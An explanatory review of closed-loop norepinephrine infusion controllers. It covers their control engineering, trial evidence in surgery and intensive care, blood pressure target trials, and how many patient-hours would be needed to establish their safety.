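Smoothing makes the pressure signal more reliable but delays the response to real changes. *Computer-controlled closed-loop norepinephrine infusion system for automated control of mean arterial pressure* (Sasaki, Kawada and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller for anaesthetised dogs that smoothed the pressure over about ten seconds. In *Norepinephrine weaning in septic shock patients by closed loop control* (Merouani, Guignard and colleagues, 2008), the controller took a reading every ten seconds for seven minutes and used the median of the 42 values. A few false readings barely move a median,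 so a nurse could draw blood through the arterial line without disturbing the dose. But after a sudden real drop, the median stays near the old pressure until about half the readings are low, which takes three and a half minutes.

The sensor adds its own delay. According to Felippe and colleagues, an arm cuff in these systems measures blood pressure about once a minute, and the treatment takes effect two to four minutes after the pressure changes. A finger sensor and an arterial line measure continuously, though the finger sensor sometimes pauses to recalibrate. Felippe and colleagues give a total delay of 10 to 30 seconds for controllers with an arterial line, but this can't include the drug's full effect, because they also write that a change in the norepinephrine rate takes three to five minutes to act on the pressure. With an arterial line, most of the delay therefore comes from the drug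 and the patient, so a faster computer would hardly shorten it.

Engineers often describe the patient's response with three numbers. Tasoujian, Salavati and colleagues (2019), in *Robust delay-dependent LPV output-feedback blood pressure control with real-time Bayesian estimation*, use this equation, in which ΔMAP is the change in pressure caused by the drug:

T × (rate of change of ΔMAP) + ΔMAP = K × (infusion rate τ seconds ago)

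K is the patient's sensitivity, meaning how much a given infusion rate eventually raises the pressure. The pure delay, τ, is the time before the pressure starts to change. T is the lag time, which is how long the pressure then takes to reach about 63% of its final change. Tasoujian and colleagues estimated these values during a six-hour experiment on a pig receiving phenylephrine, another vasopressor, and allowed for delays of up to 100 seconds. Even in this one animal, the estimated delay varied, peaking just after the first infusion and then slowly shrinking.

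Patients also respond differently to the same drug. *A risk-aware individualized blood pressure target to avoid hypotension in surgery* (Buré, Joachim and Di Meglio, 2026) cites a group of surgical patients in whom a single quick dose of norepinephrine raised MAP by a median of 24%. For the middle half of the patients, the rise ranged from 15% to 31%.

### From on-off control to PID

On-off control works like a simple thermostat. Felippe and colleagues describe an early system for caesarean sections that gave 100 micrograms of phenylephrine per minute whenever the woman's systolic pressure (the upper number in a blood pressure reading) was below her baseline, and stopped the drug when it was above. This kept 94.6% of readings within 20% of baseline, but the pressure oscillated because the woman always received either the full rate or nothing.

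Proportional control makes the dose depend on the size of the error. A later system for the same operation ran the pump at 30 millilitres per hour when pressure was at baseline, adding 3 millilitres per hour for each percentage point below baseline and subtracting 3 for each point above. The pump therefore ran at 45 millilitres per hour when pressure was 5% below baseline and stopped when it was 10% above.

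This system took a cuff reading once a minute, and control was better when the pump gave each minute's dose all at once instead of spreading it over the minute. Felippe and colleagues suggest that the quick dose better matched the timing of the measurements.

A purely proportional controller can't completely remove the error caused by a lasting disturbance, because it adds to the dose only while there is an error. Suppose a patient's MAP is 40 + 100u, where u is the norepinephrine dose in micrograms per kilogram per minute. At a dose of 0.30, his MAP is at its target of 70. Then something lowers his pressure by 10 and keeps it down. If the controller sets the dose at 0.30 plus 0.005 times the error, his MAP will settle at 63.3.

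PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative, solves this by adding two terms. With e for the error (target minus measured MAP), the formula is:

u(t) = Kp × e(t) + Ki × ∫ e(t) dt + Kd × de(t)/dt

- The proportional term responds to how low the pressure is now. A MAP of 58 calls for more drug than a MAP of 67.
- The integral term responds to how low the pressure has been, and for how long. If MAP has stayed at 67 for ten minutes, the patient needs a higher maintenance dose, and this term gradually supplies it.
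- The derivative term responds to the direction of change. It adds drug while the pressure is falling and holds back while the pressure is recovering.

The three constants, called gains, set the weight of each term. Sasaki and colleagues based theirs on the average response of four dogs. They also weighted low pressure more heavily than high pressure, so a MAP 10 mmHg below target counted as an error of about 20. With a target of 60 and a steady MAP of 50, the proportional term would give 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute at once, and the integral term would add about 0.03 for every minute the pressure stayed there. If MAP were recovering by 5 mmHg per minute, the derivative term would subtract about 0.03.

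Parts of this approach date back to at least 1977. *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure* (Baykuziyev, Khan and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller from that year for nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure. It multiplied the error by a constant and added the result to a base rate. After each reading, it also moved the base rate slightly up or down, which served as a crude integral term.

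Rule-based control replaces the formula with if-then statements. One design in *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration* (Lopez, Marrero Bermudez and colleagues, 2026) raises the rate only if the pressure is below target and not already rising. It holds the rate if the pressure is rising and lowers the rate gently if the pressure is too high. This design uses fuzzy logic, in which a pressure can count as partly "low" and partly "near target". The controller blends the matching rules, so the dose doesn't jump when the pressure crosses a threshold. Merouani and colleagues also used fuzzy logic.

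Lopez and colleagues tested ten controllers on a rig with real pumps and tubing. They tuned each type twice, once aggressively, to reach the target in four to six minutes, and once conservatively, to reach it in seven to ten. Some controllers overshot the target and others never reached it. Choosing a particular type of controller therefore does little to ensure good control unless its gains are also suitable.

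### Why delay makes the dose swing

Suppose the invented patient's MAP is again 10 below target, but a different controller sets his dose. At each step, it adds 0.005 times the error to the current dose. This is pure integral control, since the dose becomes a running total of past errors. The first step adds 0.05, which raises his MAP by 5, so each correction should remove half of the error.

The rule works as intended if the drug takes effect before the next reading. If every dose change takes three steps longer to show in the pressure, the same rule gives a very different result for the same patient and disturbance.

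| Controller | Error at each step (mmHg) |
|---|---|
| No delay | 10, 5, 2.5 |
| Three-step delay | 10, 10, 10, 10, 5, 0, −5, −10, −12.5, −12.5, −10, −5, 1.25, 7.5, 12.5, 15 |
| Three-step delay, corrections one-fifth the size | 10, 10, 10, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5.1, 4.3, 3.6, 3.0 |
| Three-step delay, one correction every four steps | 10, 10, 10, 10, 5, 5, 5, 5, 2.5 |

In the second row, MAP climbs to 82.5 and then drops to 55, below its starting value of 60, and the swings keep growing.

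The first four readings are all 10 too low because none of the added drug has acted yet. Each increase of 0.05 is reasonable for the reading that prompted it, but by the time MAP starts to rise, four of them have raised the dose from 0.30 to 0.50, when 0.40 would have been enough. The excess then pushes the pressure too high, and the controller overcorrects in the other direction. A nurse who raised the dose at every glance without waiting for the drug to work would get the same result. The delay causes the oscillation, since the same rule brings MAP smoothly to its target when there is no delay.

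The methods in the last two rows are stable because they allow for the delay, but they are slower. With smaller corrections, the error is still 3 after 11 steps. Waiting for each correction to take effect reduces it to 2.5 after eight steps, but during the wait the controller doesn't respond if the patient suddenly gets worse.

Whether a correction is safe also depends on the patient, so the same gains can suit one patient and be dangerous for another. If the drug raised this man's pressure only half as much, the original rule would still overshoot with a three-step delay, but the swings would die away. In Sasaki and colleagues' experiment, one dog's pressure and dose oscillated slightly, then gradually settled. The researchers name fixed gains as a limitation of their design.

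*Delay-Dependent Output-Feedback Control for Blood Pressure Regulation Using LPV Techniques* (2019) also identifies large, varying delays as a source of instability, and notes that a controller designed to work for any delay tends to be too cautious when the delay is short. Felippe and colleagues conclude that a controller that is safe with one monitor and pump may become unsafe with another pair that takes longer to pass on the data.

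The septic shock trial by Merouani and colleagues may contain a real example. Their controller changed the dose every seven minutes, but MAP peaked about 15 minutes after the dose did. The controller could therefore make about two changes before the first had its greatest effect. In the patient whose record they show, the dose rose and fell in waves, and MAP slowly oscillated around the target. They suggest that the waves matched the patient's changing needs, which is possible, but a delayed loop could produce the same pattern even if those needs were constant. The 15 minutes is also a rough estimate of the delay, because in a closed loop the dose and the pressure affect each other.

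### Windup, dead bands and rate limits

Integral windup occurs when the controller keeps adding up errors after the pump has reached its limit. Suppose staff have capped the invented patient's dose at 0.35. After the disturbance he needs 0.40, so his MAP stays at 65, with an error of 5. At each step the controller adds 0.025 to its calculated dose, but the pump can't deliver the increase. After ten steps the calculated dose is 0.60, while the patient still receives 0.35.

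If the disturbance then ends, his MAP rises to 75 and the controller starts subtracting 0.025 per step from 0.60. It needs ten steps to get back to 0.35, and until then the patient keeps receiving the maximum dose with his pressure above target. The usual remedy, called anti-windup, is to stop adding up the error while the pump is at its limit. The dose would then begin to fall at the first high reading. Sasaki and colleagues' controller lacked anti-windup and instead stopped the norepinephrine completely when MAP was more than 10 above target. They recommend adding anti-windup before veterinary clinics use the system. The PID controller of Lopez and colleagues lets the accumulated error fade once MAP is within 5 of the target.

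A dead band is a range around the target in which the controller does not change the dose. It prevents constant small changes in response to noise, but the pressure may settle at the edge of the range. With a target of 70, a dead band of 5 on either side and no delay, the invented patient's MAP would rise from 60 to 65 and stay there, which might not satisfy the doctor who chose the target.

A rate limit restricts how much the dose can change at one time. Merouani and colleagues allowed changes of up to 20% every seven minutes. If the dose was above 1 milligram per hour and two consecutive changes of 20% were due, an alarm sounded and a member of the medical team had to assess the patient and approve or reject the change. The controller therefore worked at level four for small adjustments and at level three for large ones.

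This limit gives staff time to notice a mistake, such as a dose that climbs because of a false reading, but it also slows a correct response. At 20% per step, doubling the dose takes four changes spread over 21 minutes. That may be acceptable for weaning a stable patient off norepinephrine, which was the purpose of the trial, but it is too slow for a patient whose MAP has just fallen from 70 to 58.

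### Measuring how well it works

Researchers usually express each reading as a percentage error, which is the measured pressure minus the target, divided by the target. If the target is 70, a MAP of 63 has an error of −10%. They then summarise the errors with four measures.

- Median performance error (MDPE) is the median with plus and minus signs kept. It indicates whether the pressure tends to be too high or too low.
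- Median absolute performance error (MDAPE) ignores the signs and gives the typical distance from the target.
- Wobble is the typical distance of a patient's errors from that patient's own MDPE. It measures how much the pressure moves around.
- Divergence is the trend in the size of the error. A negative value means that control is improving.

Two dogs in Sasaki and colleagues' study illustrate the difference. The first had an MDPE of −3.6%, an MDAPE of 3.6% and a wobble of 0.5%, so its pressure was steady but about 2 mmHg too low. The fifth had an MDPE of −0.2%, and its MDAPE and wobble were both 1.9%, so its pressure varied more but was centred on the target.

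Because the MDAPE is a median, it can miss short emergencies. If a patient's MAP dropped to 40 for five minutes in a four-hour operation, those minutes would make up about 2% of the readings and barely affect the MDAPE. A measure can also miss a drop that happens outside the period it covers. Sasaki and colleagues calculated their measures from the last 15 minutes of each half-hour test, which left out the initial fall to a median of 47. Time in target, the share of treatment time with the pressure inside a chosen range, would count a five-minute drop, but it doesn't distinguish a MAP of 40 from one just below the range.

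### DIVA and ADIVA

A complex controller can perform worse than a simple one. DIVA, a double intravenous vasopressor automated system, is a rule-based controller for caesarean sections under spinal anaesthesia. It gives small doses of phenylephrine when systolic pressure is below baseline, or ephedrine if the heart rate is also below 60. Its developers in Singapore then built an advanced version, ADIVA, which adjusts the speed of each dose to the trend in pressure. If the pressure has fallen over the previous ten seconds, ADIVA gives the dose within 4.5 to 13.5 seconds. If the pressure has risen, it spreads the dose over 30 seconds, as DIVA always does.

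In *Evaluating an advanced double intravenous vasopressor automated system to treat hypotension*, Tan, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) randomised women to one of two systems and analysed data from 94 of them. A finger sensor supplied the blood pressure readings.

| Measure | DIVA | ADIVA |
|---|---|---|
| MDAPE | 9.5% | 13.1% |
| Wobble | 6.3% | 8.3% |
| MDPE | 3.2% | 5.4% |
| Readings below 80% of baseline | 5.8% | 8.8% |

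The difference in MDPE could be due to chance. About four in five women in each group had at least one reading below 80% of baseline.

Felippe and colleagues blame reacting to trends in a noisy signal. This is plausible, because if two readings ten seconds apart are each wrong by 2 mmHg in opposite directions, a steady pressure can appear to be falling by 24 mmHg per minute. Without smoothing, the derivative term of Sasaki and colleagues' controller would then add about 0.15 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, nearly half the median dose their dogs received.

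The trial can't show that this was the cause, because ADIVA differed from DIVA in two other ways. It gave a larger dose when the pressure was below 80% of baseline, and it began treatment at 110% of baseline instead of 100%. The earlier start would tend to hold the pressure above baseline, and the researchers measured the error from baseline, so part of the higher MDAPE may come from what ADIVA was designed to do. Tan and colleagues suggest both the early start and the fast doses as explanations. A trial that changed only the speed of the doses could separate their effects.

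### A target without a diagnosis

A person chooses the target for each of these controllers. In Sasaki and colleagues' system, the user enters the target MAP. Rinehart and colleagues set the target at a systolic pressure of 130 mmHg for all 12 of their patients.

The controller also has no information about why the pressure is low. The invented patient's pressure could have fallen by 10 mmHg because of deeper sedation, a worsening infection, bleeding or a failing heart, and in each case the controller would calculate the same error and raise the dose. *Journal of clinical monitoring and computing end of year summary 2018* (Saugel, Flick and colleagues, 2019) summarises a simulation study of closed-loop vasopressor control and repeats the developers' warning that such a controller is not a solution for every kind of low pressure, for example when the cause is low blood volume or heart failure.

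Mean arterial pressure (MAP) depends on both the heart's output and the resistance of the blood vessels, and one pressure reading can't separate the two. In a study in dogs, Uemura, Kawada and colleagues (2017), in *Computer-controlled closed-loop drug infusion system for automated hemodynamic resuscitation*, therefore had their controller also use the heart's output and filling pressures to estimate vessel resistance and blood volume. It then adjusted norepinephrine to correct the resistance and fluid to correct the volume. A user still had to set targets for both the pressure and the heart's output, and the method needs measurements that many patients don't have.

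In a method by Buré and colleagues, software proposes the target instead. It measures a patient's response to norepinephrine for about ten minutes, then searches for the lowest MAP target, with a matching dose, that keeps the predicted risk of a reading below 65 within a chosen limit, such as 5%. A clinician must approve the dose. If the software finds no target that meets the limit, it makes no recommendation and the clinician decides.

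In a simulation with 4,096 virtual patients, it recommended a dose for 74% of them, and 6.9% of those had a reading below 65. With the same fitted models but a fixed target of 70 for everyone, 25% had a reading below 65. A higher fixed target of 89 also worked, but it required nearly three times as much norepinephrine.

The forecasts were overconfident on records from 31 real patients, where pressures predicted to occur 5% of the time occurred 8.4% of the time. The model also includes only MAP and norepinephrine. If an anaesthetist deepens the anaesthesia during those ten minutes, the pressure falls, and the software may underestimate how strongly the patient responds to the drug.

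## What trials of automatic infusion have shown

In randomised trials, closed-loop controllers have kept blood pressure in its target range for much more of the time than staff did by hand. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues searched for trials published up to June 2025 and pooled six, the newest from 2024. In the five that measured time in target, patients on a controller spent 33.9 percentage points more of the study period in range than patients under manual control (95% interval 20.4 to 47.5). They also spent 18.2 points less of the period with low pressure (7.5 to 29.0). Over a twelve-hour shift, these differences would come to about four more hours in range and two fewer hours of low pressure, but most of the trials lasted only two to four hours.

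It is much less clear whether the patients did better. In the three trials that reported major adverse events, the pooled risk was 27% lower with a controller (risk ratio 0.73). But the confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 3.44, so the data are compatible with anything from an 85% reduction to a more than threefold increase. Total norepinephrine doses did not clearly differ, and no trial found a significant difference in how long patients stayed in intensive care.

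Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues also describe a second meta-analysis from 2026, in which Chiou and colleagues combined eight trials with 640 patients. Chiou and colleagues also found steadier blood pressure but no clear reduction in the amount of drug given. A large share of the patients were women having caesarean sections, whose blood pressure falls because of the spinal anaesthetic, so the larger number of patients adds little evidence about intensive care.

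### Four trials in intensive care, not one

Four of the six trials reviewed by Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues took place in ICUs, according to both their own table and the original trial reports. Yet they write that only one did, a trial in septic shock, and that the pooled pressure results come entirely from surgical settings. Of the other three ICU trials, two enrolled patients who had just arrived in intensive care after an operation, and one enrolled patients with severe brain injury. The reviewers seem to have counted all three as "perioperative" (around the time of surgery), which is defensible for the first two but not for the brain injury trial.

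Of the 176 patients in the pooled blood pressure results, 108 were in an ICU, so the results are more relevant to intensive care than the reviewers suggest. However, the septic shock trial did not report time in target, so the 33.9-point figure for that measure is not based on any patients like the man with septic shock.

The five trials behind those results are also not fully independent, because Alexandre Joosten is an author of all five. He and two other researchers created the controller used in the heart surgery trial described below. All three consult for Edwards Lifesciences, which makes the blood pressure monitor used in that trial, and own shares in companies that develop closed-loop systems. A monitor recorded the pressures automatically, which leaves little room for biased measurement. But the researchers chose the patients, the target and the level of supervision, and these data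 include no replication by an unconnected group.

### The first two hours after surgery

*Control of Postoperative Hypotension Using a Closed-Loop System for Norepinephrine Infusion* (Desebbe, Rinehart and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of the controller at a private clinic in Lyon. The researchers randomised 40 patients having planned heart surgery and analysed 37, of whom 20 were on the controller and 17 under manual control. Each patient's study period began 15 minutes after arrival in the ICU and lasted about two hours, while the patient was still sedated. In both groups, the MAP target was 65 to 75 and software advised staff on fluids. Each nurse looked after two or three patients and set the monitor's alarms to the edges of the target range.

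| Median result | Controller | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Time with MAP 65 to 75 | 95% | 66% |
| Time with MAP below 65 | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| Time with MAP below 60 | 0% | 1.1% |
| Time above 75 while still receiving norepinephrine | 3.2% | 20.6% |
| Changes of infusion rate | 581 | 13 |

Under manual control, a typical patient's blood pressure was below 65 mmHg for about 15 of the 120 minutes, but below 60 for only about one. With the controller, it was below 65 for less than two minutes. The controller therefore mostly prevented mild dips, in patients whose pressure rarely fell far. It also saved the nurse from changing the infusion rate about every nine minutes and doing the checks after each change.

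Complications and length of stay did not differ between the groups. Patients on the controller lost less blood (a median of 805 ml against 1,200 ml), possibly because it avoided high blood pressure. Desebbe and colleagues treat this only as an idea for further study, because they compared many outcomes in few patients.

The trial excluded the patients who would have been hardest to control, including people with weak hearts, severe rhythm disturbances or poor kidney function. After randomisation, the researchers also excluded a patient whose blood vessels had widened so severely that they needed a second vasopressor, the condition in the trial that most resembled septic shock.

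One set of figures in the report needs checking. *Automated closed-loop versus manually controlled norepinephrine infusion* (2021), an earlier trial by an overlapping group, studied 30 patients having abdominal surgery. The median time with low pressure was 1.6% on the controller and 15.4% under manual control. The middle half of patients ranged from 0.9% to 2.3% on the controller and from 9.9% to 24.3% under manual control. Desebbe and colleagues give the same four limits for different patients and a different definition of low pressure. A copying error in one of the reports seems more likely than a coincidence. Such an error could affect the meta-analysis, since Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues used ranges like these to estimate how much patients varied. It would not account for the controller's better results, which also appear in the other measures.

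*Tight control of mean arterial pressure using a closed loop system* (Coeckelenbergh, Soucy-Proulx and colleagues, 2024) tested the same version of the software in two hospitals in the Paris area. The 53 patients were in intensive care after major abdominal surgery, which was a liver transplant for 40 of them. The researchers compared 26 patients on the controller with 27 under manual control, again for two hours, but this time with a target pressure of 80 to 90 mmHg.

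Patients on the controller spent a median of 80% of the time in that range, compared with 42% for the other patients. They spent 1% of the time with a MAP below 80 mmHg, compared with 26% for the other patients. But a MAP of 78 is not dangerously low for most patients, and the median time below 65 was zero in both groups. Coeckelenbergh and colleagues acknowledge that the target was higher than usual and that nurses may have aimed lower out of habit.

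The controller also kept patients' pressure higher, at a median MAP of 88, near the top of the range, compared with 84 under manual control. Both groups spent a similar share of time above 90. Some of the reduction in "low" pressure may therefore reflect a higher average instead of steadier control. About half the patients in each group had a major complication.

In both trials, an investigator stayed with the patients on the controller throughout to make sure the system worked properly. The trials therefore compared a nurse working alone to a controller with an expert beside it. Neither trial had a system failure, and in Lyon nobody overrode the controller, so there is no sign that the expert was adjusting doses. Still, the results do not show how the system performs when the person nearby has two other patients and has never used it.

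Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues rate both trials as having a low risk of bias, partly because of blinding. In the Lyon trial, the blinding they mention took place during surgery, before automatic control began. The nurses who adjusted the pump almost certainly knew that it was not under automatic control. The trials would underestimate the controller's advantage if nurses tried harder than usual because researchers were measuring them, and overestimate it if the target was unfamiliar to them.

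### Brain injury

Steady blood pressure matters more for a patient with a severe brain injury. The brain receives blood at a pressure roughly equal to mean arterial pressure (MAP) minus the pressure inside the skull. Swelling raises the pressure inside the skull, so a fall in MAP that another patient would tolerate can leave the brain with too little blood. A MAP that is too high can increase the swelling.

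In the COMAT trial, published in 2024, Joosten and colleagues studied 18 such patients within 48 hours of their arrival in intensive care. Each patient had an individual MAP target, and the goal was to stay within 5 mmHg of it for four hours. On average, MAP was within this range 95.8% of the time with the controller, compared with 42.5% under manual control. Under manual control, MAP was more than 10 mmHg above target for 22% of the time (about 53 minutes) and more than 10 mmHg below it for 7.4% (18 minutes). With the controller, both figures were close to zero.

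This is the largest improvement in any of the ICU trials, and the errors it prevented were bigger than the mild dips in Lyon. But 18 patients are too few to show whether it helped more patients recover. According to Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues, the trial also lost many participants to refusals. A larger trial in this group could measure disability months later and would be a better test of precise control than another two-hour study after routine surgery.

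### Septic shock

The septic shock trial by Merouani and colleagues is the oldest of the six, but its patients spent far longer on the controller than those in any other trial. Between December 2004 and January 2006, the researchers randomised 39 patients in one French ICU. All were on ventilators and had been receiving norepinephrine for 6 to 24 hours. To wean them off the drug, the controller adjusted the dose in 19 patients, and doctors adjusted it as they saw fit in the other 20.

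The median time to stop norepinephrine was 28.5 hours with the controller and 57.5 hours without it. Merouani and colleagues call this a shorter duration of shock, but they defined the end of shock by the dose (0.1 milligrams per hour or less), and the controller set the dose. A patient may recover at noon and stay on a small amount of norepinephrine until a doctor returns in the evening. With software that recalculates the dose every seven minutes, that patient's shock would count as over hours earlier, even though the patient recovered no faster.

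The other results suggest that this explains much of the difference. Seven patients died within 28 days in each group. Time on a ventilator did not differ significantly. Patients on the controller had a median of three days alive outside intensive care, compared with seven for the others, but this difference could also be due to chance. The controller did not clearly reduce the number of episodes with a MAP below 55. The ICU had no protocol that allowed nurses to wean patients off norepinephrine, and a comparison with such a protocol would have been fairer. Stopping the drug sooner when it is unnecessary is still worthwhile, because it can damage the fingers and toes.

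The reported doses appear to be wrong. The paper gives the median total as 0.6 micrograms per kilogram with the controller and 1.4 without. But patients were receiving 0.6 to 0.8 micrograms per kilogram every minute when they entered the trial, so they would have reached those totals within about two minutes. Milligrams per kilogram would fit the treatment times. If the same mistake affected both groups, patients on the controller still received less than half as much drug.

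### A better number and a better outcome

Time in target is a surrogate outcome, a measurement that researchers use in place of something patients care about, such as survival. Surrogates are convenient because they change quickly and in nearly every patient, but they are useful only if improving them also improves the real outcome.

Trials that assign patients to different blood pressure targets give little support for higher targets. Observational studies link low pressure to kidney injury, heart damage and death, but they are a weaker guide because the sickest patients tend to have the lowest pressure, and many of them would die whatever their pressure was.

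*Blood Pressure Targets for Adults with Vasodilatory Shock* (Angriman, Momenzade and colleagues, 2025) combined the records of 3,352 patients from three such trials. The patients had low blood pressure because their blood vessels had widened, most often from sepsis. With lower targets, the risk of death within 90 days was 0.93 times the risk with higher targets or usual care (interval 0.76 to 1.07), a difference of 2.6 percentage points according to NEJM Journal Watch. The results suggest a benefit from lower targets but do not rule out a small harm.

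Most of those patients came from the 65 Trial, which randomised 2,600 people aged 65 or over in British ICUs to a MAP target of 60 to 65 or to usual care. The median vasopressor dose was about a third lower in the low-target group. Within 90 days, 41.0% of that group had died, compared with 43.8% under usual care, a difference that could be due to chance. The lower target did not cause an obvious increase in deaths, although many patients would have counted as hypotensive by the standards of the closed-loop trials.

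A more recent trial found harm from a high target. *Efficacy of targeting high mean arterial pressure for older patients* (Endo, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2025) randomised 518 people aged 65 or over with septic shock in 29 Japanese hospitals. Staff aimed for a MAP of 80 to 85 in the high-target group and 65 to 70 in the low-target group, for up to 72 hours. Within 90 days, 39.3% of the high-target group had died, compared with 28.6% of the low-target group. The difference of 10.7 percentage points (2.6 to 18.9) is about one extra death for every nine patients treated to the high target.

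The researchers stopped this trial early, which tends to exaggerate an effect. In the high-target group, 16% of patients had previously been free of other illnesses, compared with 24% in the other group, although adjusting for differences between the groups gave similar results. The higher drug doses are one possible cause of the deaths. Over 72 hours, the high-target group received a median of 15.6 milligrams of norepinephrine, against 9.6 milligrams in the other group, and nearly three times as much vasopressin, a second vasopressor. Sixteen of its patients died before reaching the target, compared with five in the other group. The target pressure cannot have killed those 16, because they never reached it. The drugs may have harmed them, or they may have been too ill to reach any high target.

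The range of 80 to 85 is within the controller's target of 80 to 90 after liver transplants. The transplant patients were different from those in Japan, so the Japanese result does not show that the target was wrong for them. But if a controller had treated the high-target group in Japan, it would probably have done very well on time in target, and more patients might still have died than in the lower-target group.

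The combined evidence is less stark. *Higher Versus Lower Mean Arterial Blood Pressure Targets in Vasodilatory Shock* (Long and Gottlieb, 2026) covers four trials with 3,873 patients. With higher targets, the death rate at 28 days was 3.4 percentage points higher and heart rhythm disturbances were 1.5 points more common, but deaths at 90 days did not differ. The best target may also depend on the disease. The George Institute's fact sheet *STEPCARE* (2026) describes a trial that randomises patients after cardiac arrest to a pressure above 65 or above 85, and measures survival at 180 days, brain function and quality of life.

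Blood pressure may not be the best variable to control. In *Personalized Hemodynamic Resuscitation Targeting Capillary Refill Time in Early Septic Shock*, doctors guided treatment by capillary refill, the time skin takes to regain its colour after being pressed. Researchers compared every patient in this group with every patient under usual care, first on survival, then on time with organ support, then on length of stay. Patients in the refill group did better in 48.9% of the comparisons and worse in 42.1%. Most of the advantage came from less time on organ support, and deaths differed little.

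A smaller trial, *Targeted Tissue Perfusion Versus Macrocirculatory-Guided Standard Care in Patients With Septic Shock* (2026), was less encouraging. Doctors monitored the blood supply to the tissues and accepted a lower MAP than guidelines recommend, but patients did not gain more days alive with normal lactate and without drugs to support circulation. Deaths were similar in the two groups, at 24 and 27. These two trials do not settle how to guide treatment, but a controller that measures only MAP cannot follow either approach.

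### Insulin and sedation

Intensive care doctors have long disagreed about how tightly to control blood sugar. In 2001, researchers in Leuven, Belgium, reported that using insulin to keep blood sugar in the normal range cut deaths in a surgical ICU from 8.0% to 4.6%. Many hospitals adopted the practice. The NICE-SUGAR trial, published in 2009, then tested it in about 6,000 patients in several countries. Within 90 days, 27.5% of patients with a target of 81 to 108 milligrams per decilitre had died, compared with 24.9% of those with a target of 180 or less. Dangerously low blood sugar occurred in 6.8% of the first group and 0.5% of the second.

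The target may have been sound, but nurses measured blood sugar only at intervals, so aiming close to the lower limit sometimes took patients below it. The TGC-fast trial, published in 2023, came close to testing this explanation. It enrolled more than 9,000 Belgian patients, and software advised nurses on insulin doses for the tight-control group. Only 1.0% of that group had dangerously low blood sugar, compared with 0.7% under looser control. Better control had removed most of the danger, but the tight-control patients did not leave intensive care any sooner, and 10.5% of them died within 90 days, compared with 10.1% of the other group. None of the patients received early intravenous feeding, which raises blood sugar and was common in the first Leuven trial, so tight control may have had less to correct.

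Fully automatic insulin delivery also does well at keeping blood glucose in its target range. In a 2013 trial in Cambridge, 24 ICU patients received either automatic insulin or the hospital's usual treatment for 48 hours. The median share of time in a narrow target range was 54% with automatic insulin and 19% with usual treatment. As with norepinephrine, the trial was too small to show an effect on survival.

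For sedation, the difficulty is measuring how sedated the patient is. *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* (Eichhorn, 2026) covers a meta-analysis of automatic dosing during surgery, when the patient should be unconscious throughout. ICU staff, however, often want a patient calm but easy to wake. In the Japanese septic shock trial, for example, doctors aimed for a score between −3 and 0 on a scale where 0 means alert and calm. A nurse finds the score by watching and speaking to the patient. An automatic system would need a sensor to replace the nurse's assessment, and evidence from deeply anaesthetised patients does not show that such a sensor works under light sedation.

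### Why precision could still matter

Trials that compare different blood pressure targets cannot show that manual control is as good as automatic control at the same target. If a target proves harmful, that is evidence against the target rather than against precise control. Staff can enter a different target in the controller, such as a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg if the evidence favours it.

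More precise control might also let doctors safely choose a lower target. Suppose MAP follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 6 mmHg under manual control and 2 mmHg with a controller. To keep MAP above 65 mmHg for 97.5% of the time, a nurse would have to hold the average at about 77 (65 + 1.96 × 6), while the controller could hold it at about 69 (65 + 1.96 × 2). The patient would then need less norepinephrine, and the 65 Trial and the Japanese trial both suggest that less may be better.

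The existing trials could not show this benefit because both groups had the same target. In Lyon, for example, the median total dose was 0.38 milligrams in each group. A better trial would let the controller run at a lower average and compare drug doses, kidney injury and survival.

Controllers could also improve trials that compare blood pressure targets. In the Japanese trial, the control group's pressure was above its intended range, which reduced the difference between the two groups. Automatic control could keep each group within its range, making it easier to tell which target is best.

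A trial to test whether the controller itself affects survival would have to be very large. The 65 Trial needed about 2,600 patients for a 90% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 35% to 29%. Detecting a fall half that size would take about 10,000. Keeping blood pressure steadier at the same target changes treatment less than setting a new target does, so its effect on deaths could easily be that small or smaller. The six closed-loop trials had 215 patients in total, about half of them under manual control. They found no clear difference in outcomes, which is to be expected with so few patients, whether or not the controller helps.

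### Too few hours to judge safety

A controller that improves the average patient's treatment could still occasionally cause a disaster. The hours that patients spent under automatic control in the four ICU trials roughly indicate how rare an accident the trials could have detected.

| Trial | Patients on controller | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desebbe and colleagues | 20 | 2 | 40 |
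| Coeckelenbergh and colleagues | 26 | 2 | 52 |
| COMAT | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Merouani and colleagues | 19 | 28.5 (median) | about 540 |

The three shorter trials total 116 hours. The table in the meta-analysis gives 118 because it swaps the group sizes in the liver transplant trial. If the table also swaps the group sizes in COMAT, 12 patients were on the controller instead of six, and the correct total would be 140. The septic shock trial brings the ICU total to roughly 660 hours, but its contribution is estimated from the median. The two operating-room trials add 34 patients, each for the length of an operation. A completed pilot study in Brussels, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva as *Computer Assisted Vasopressor Titration in Critically Ill Patients*, planned for only 10 to 12 ICU patients.

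Even if the device caused no serious accidents in those 660 hours, the true accident rate could still be above zero. If accidents happen at random at a constant rate *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so after *n* hours without an accident, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

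The 660 hours can rule out only a rate above one accident every 220 hours. At that rate, a patient who spent 28.5 hours on the controller, the median in septic shock, would have about a one in eight risk of an accident. The true risk is probably much lower, but these trials cannot show that. The faster controller ran for 116 hours in the three shorter trials, which can rule out only a rate above one accident every 39 hours or so. Most of the 660 hours come from the slower septic shock controller, which needed a doctor's approval for large changes.

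To show a serious accident rate below one in 10,000 hours, researchers would need about 30,000 hours without an accident. That is around 1,050 patients treated for as long as those with septic shock, or 15,000 two-hour sessions. If one accident occurred, they would need about 47,000 hours. One in 10,000 is not an especially strict standard, because a unit with five patients on controllers at all times would accumulate 120 hours a day and have a serious accident about every 12 weeks.

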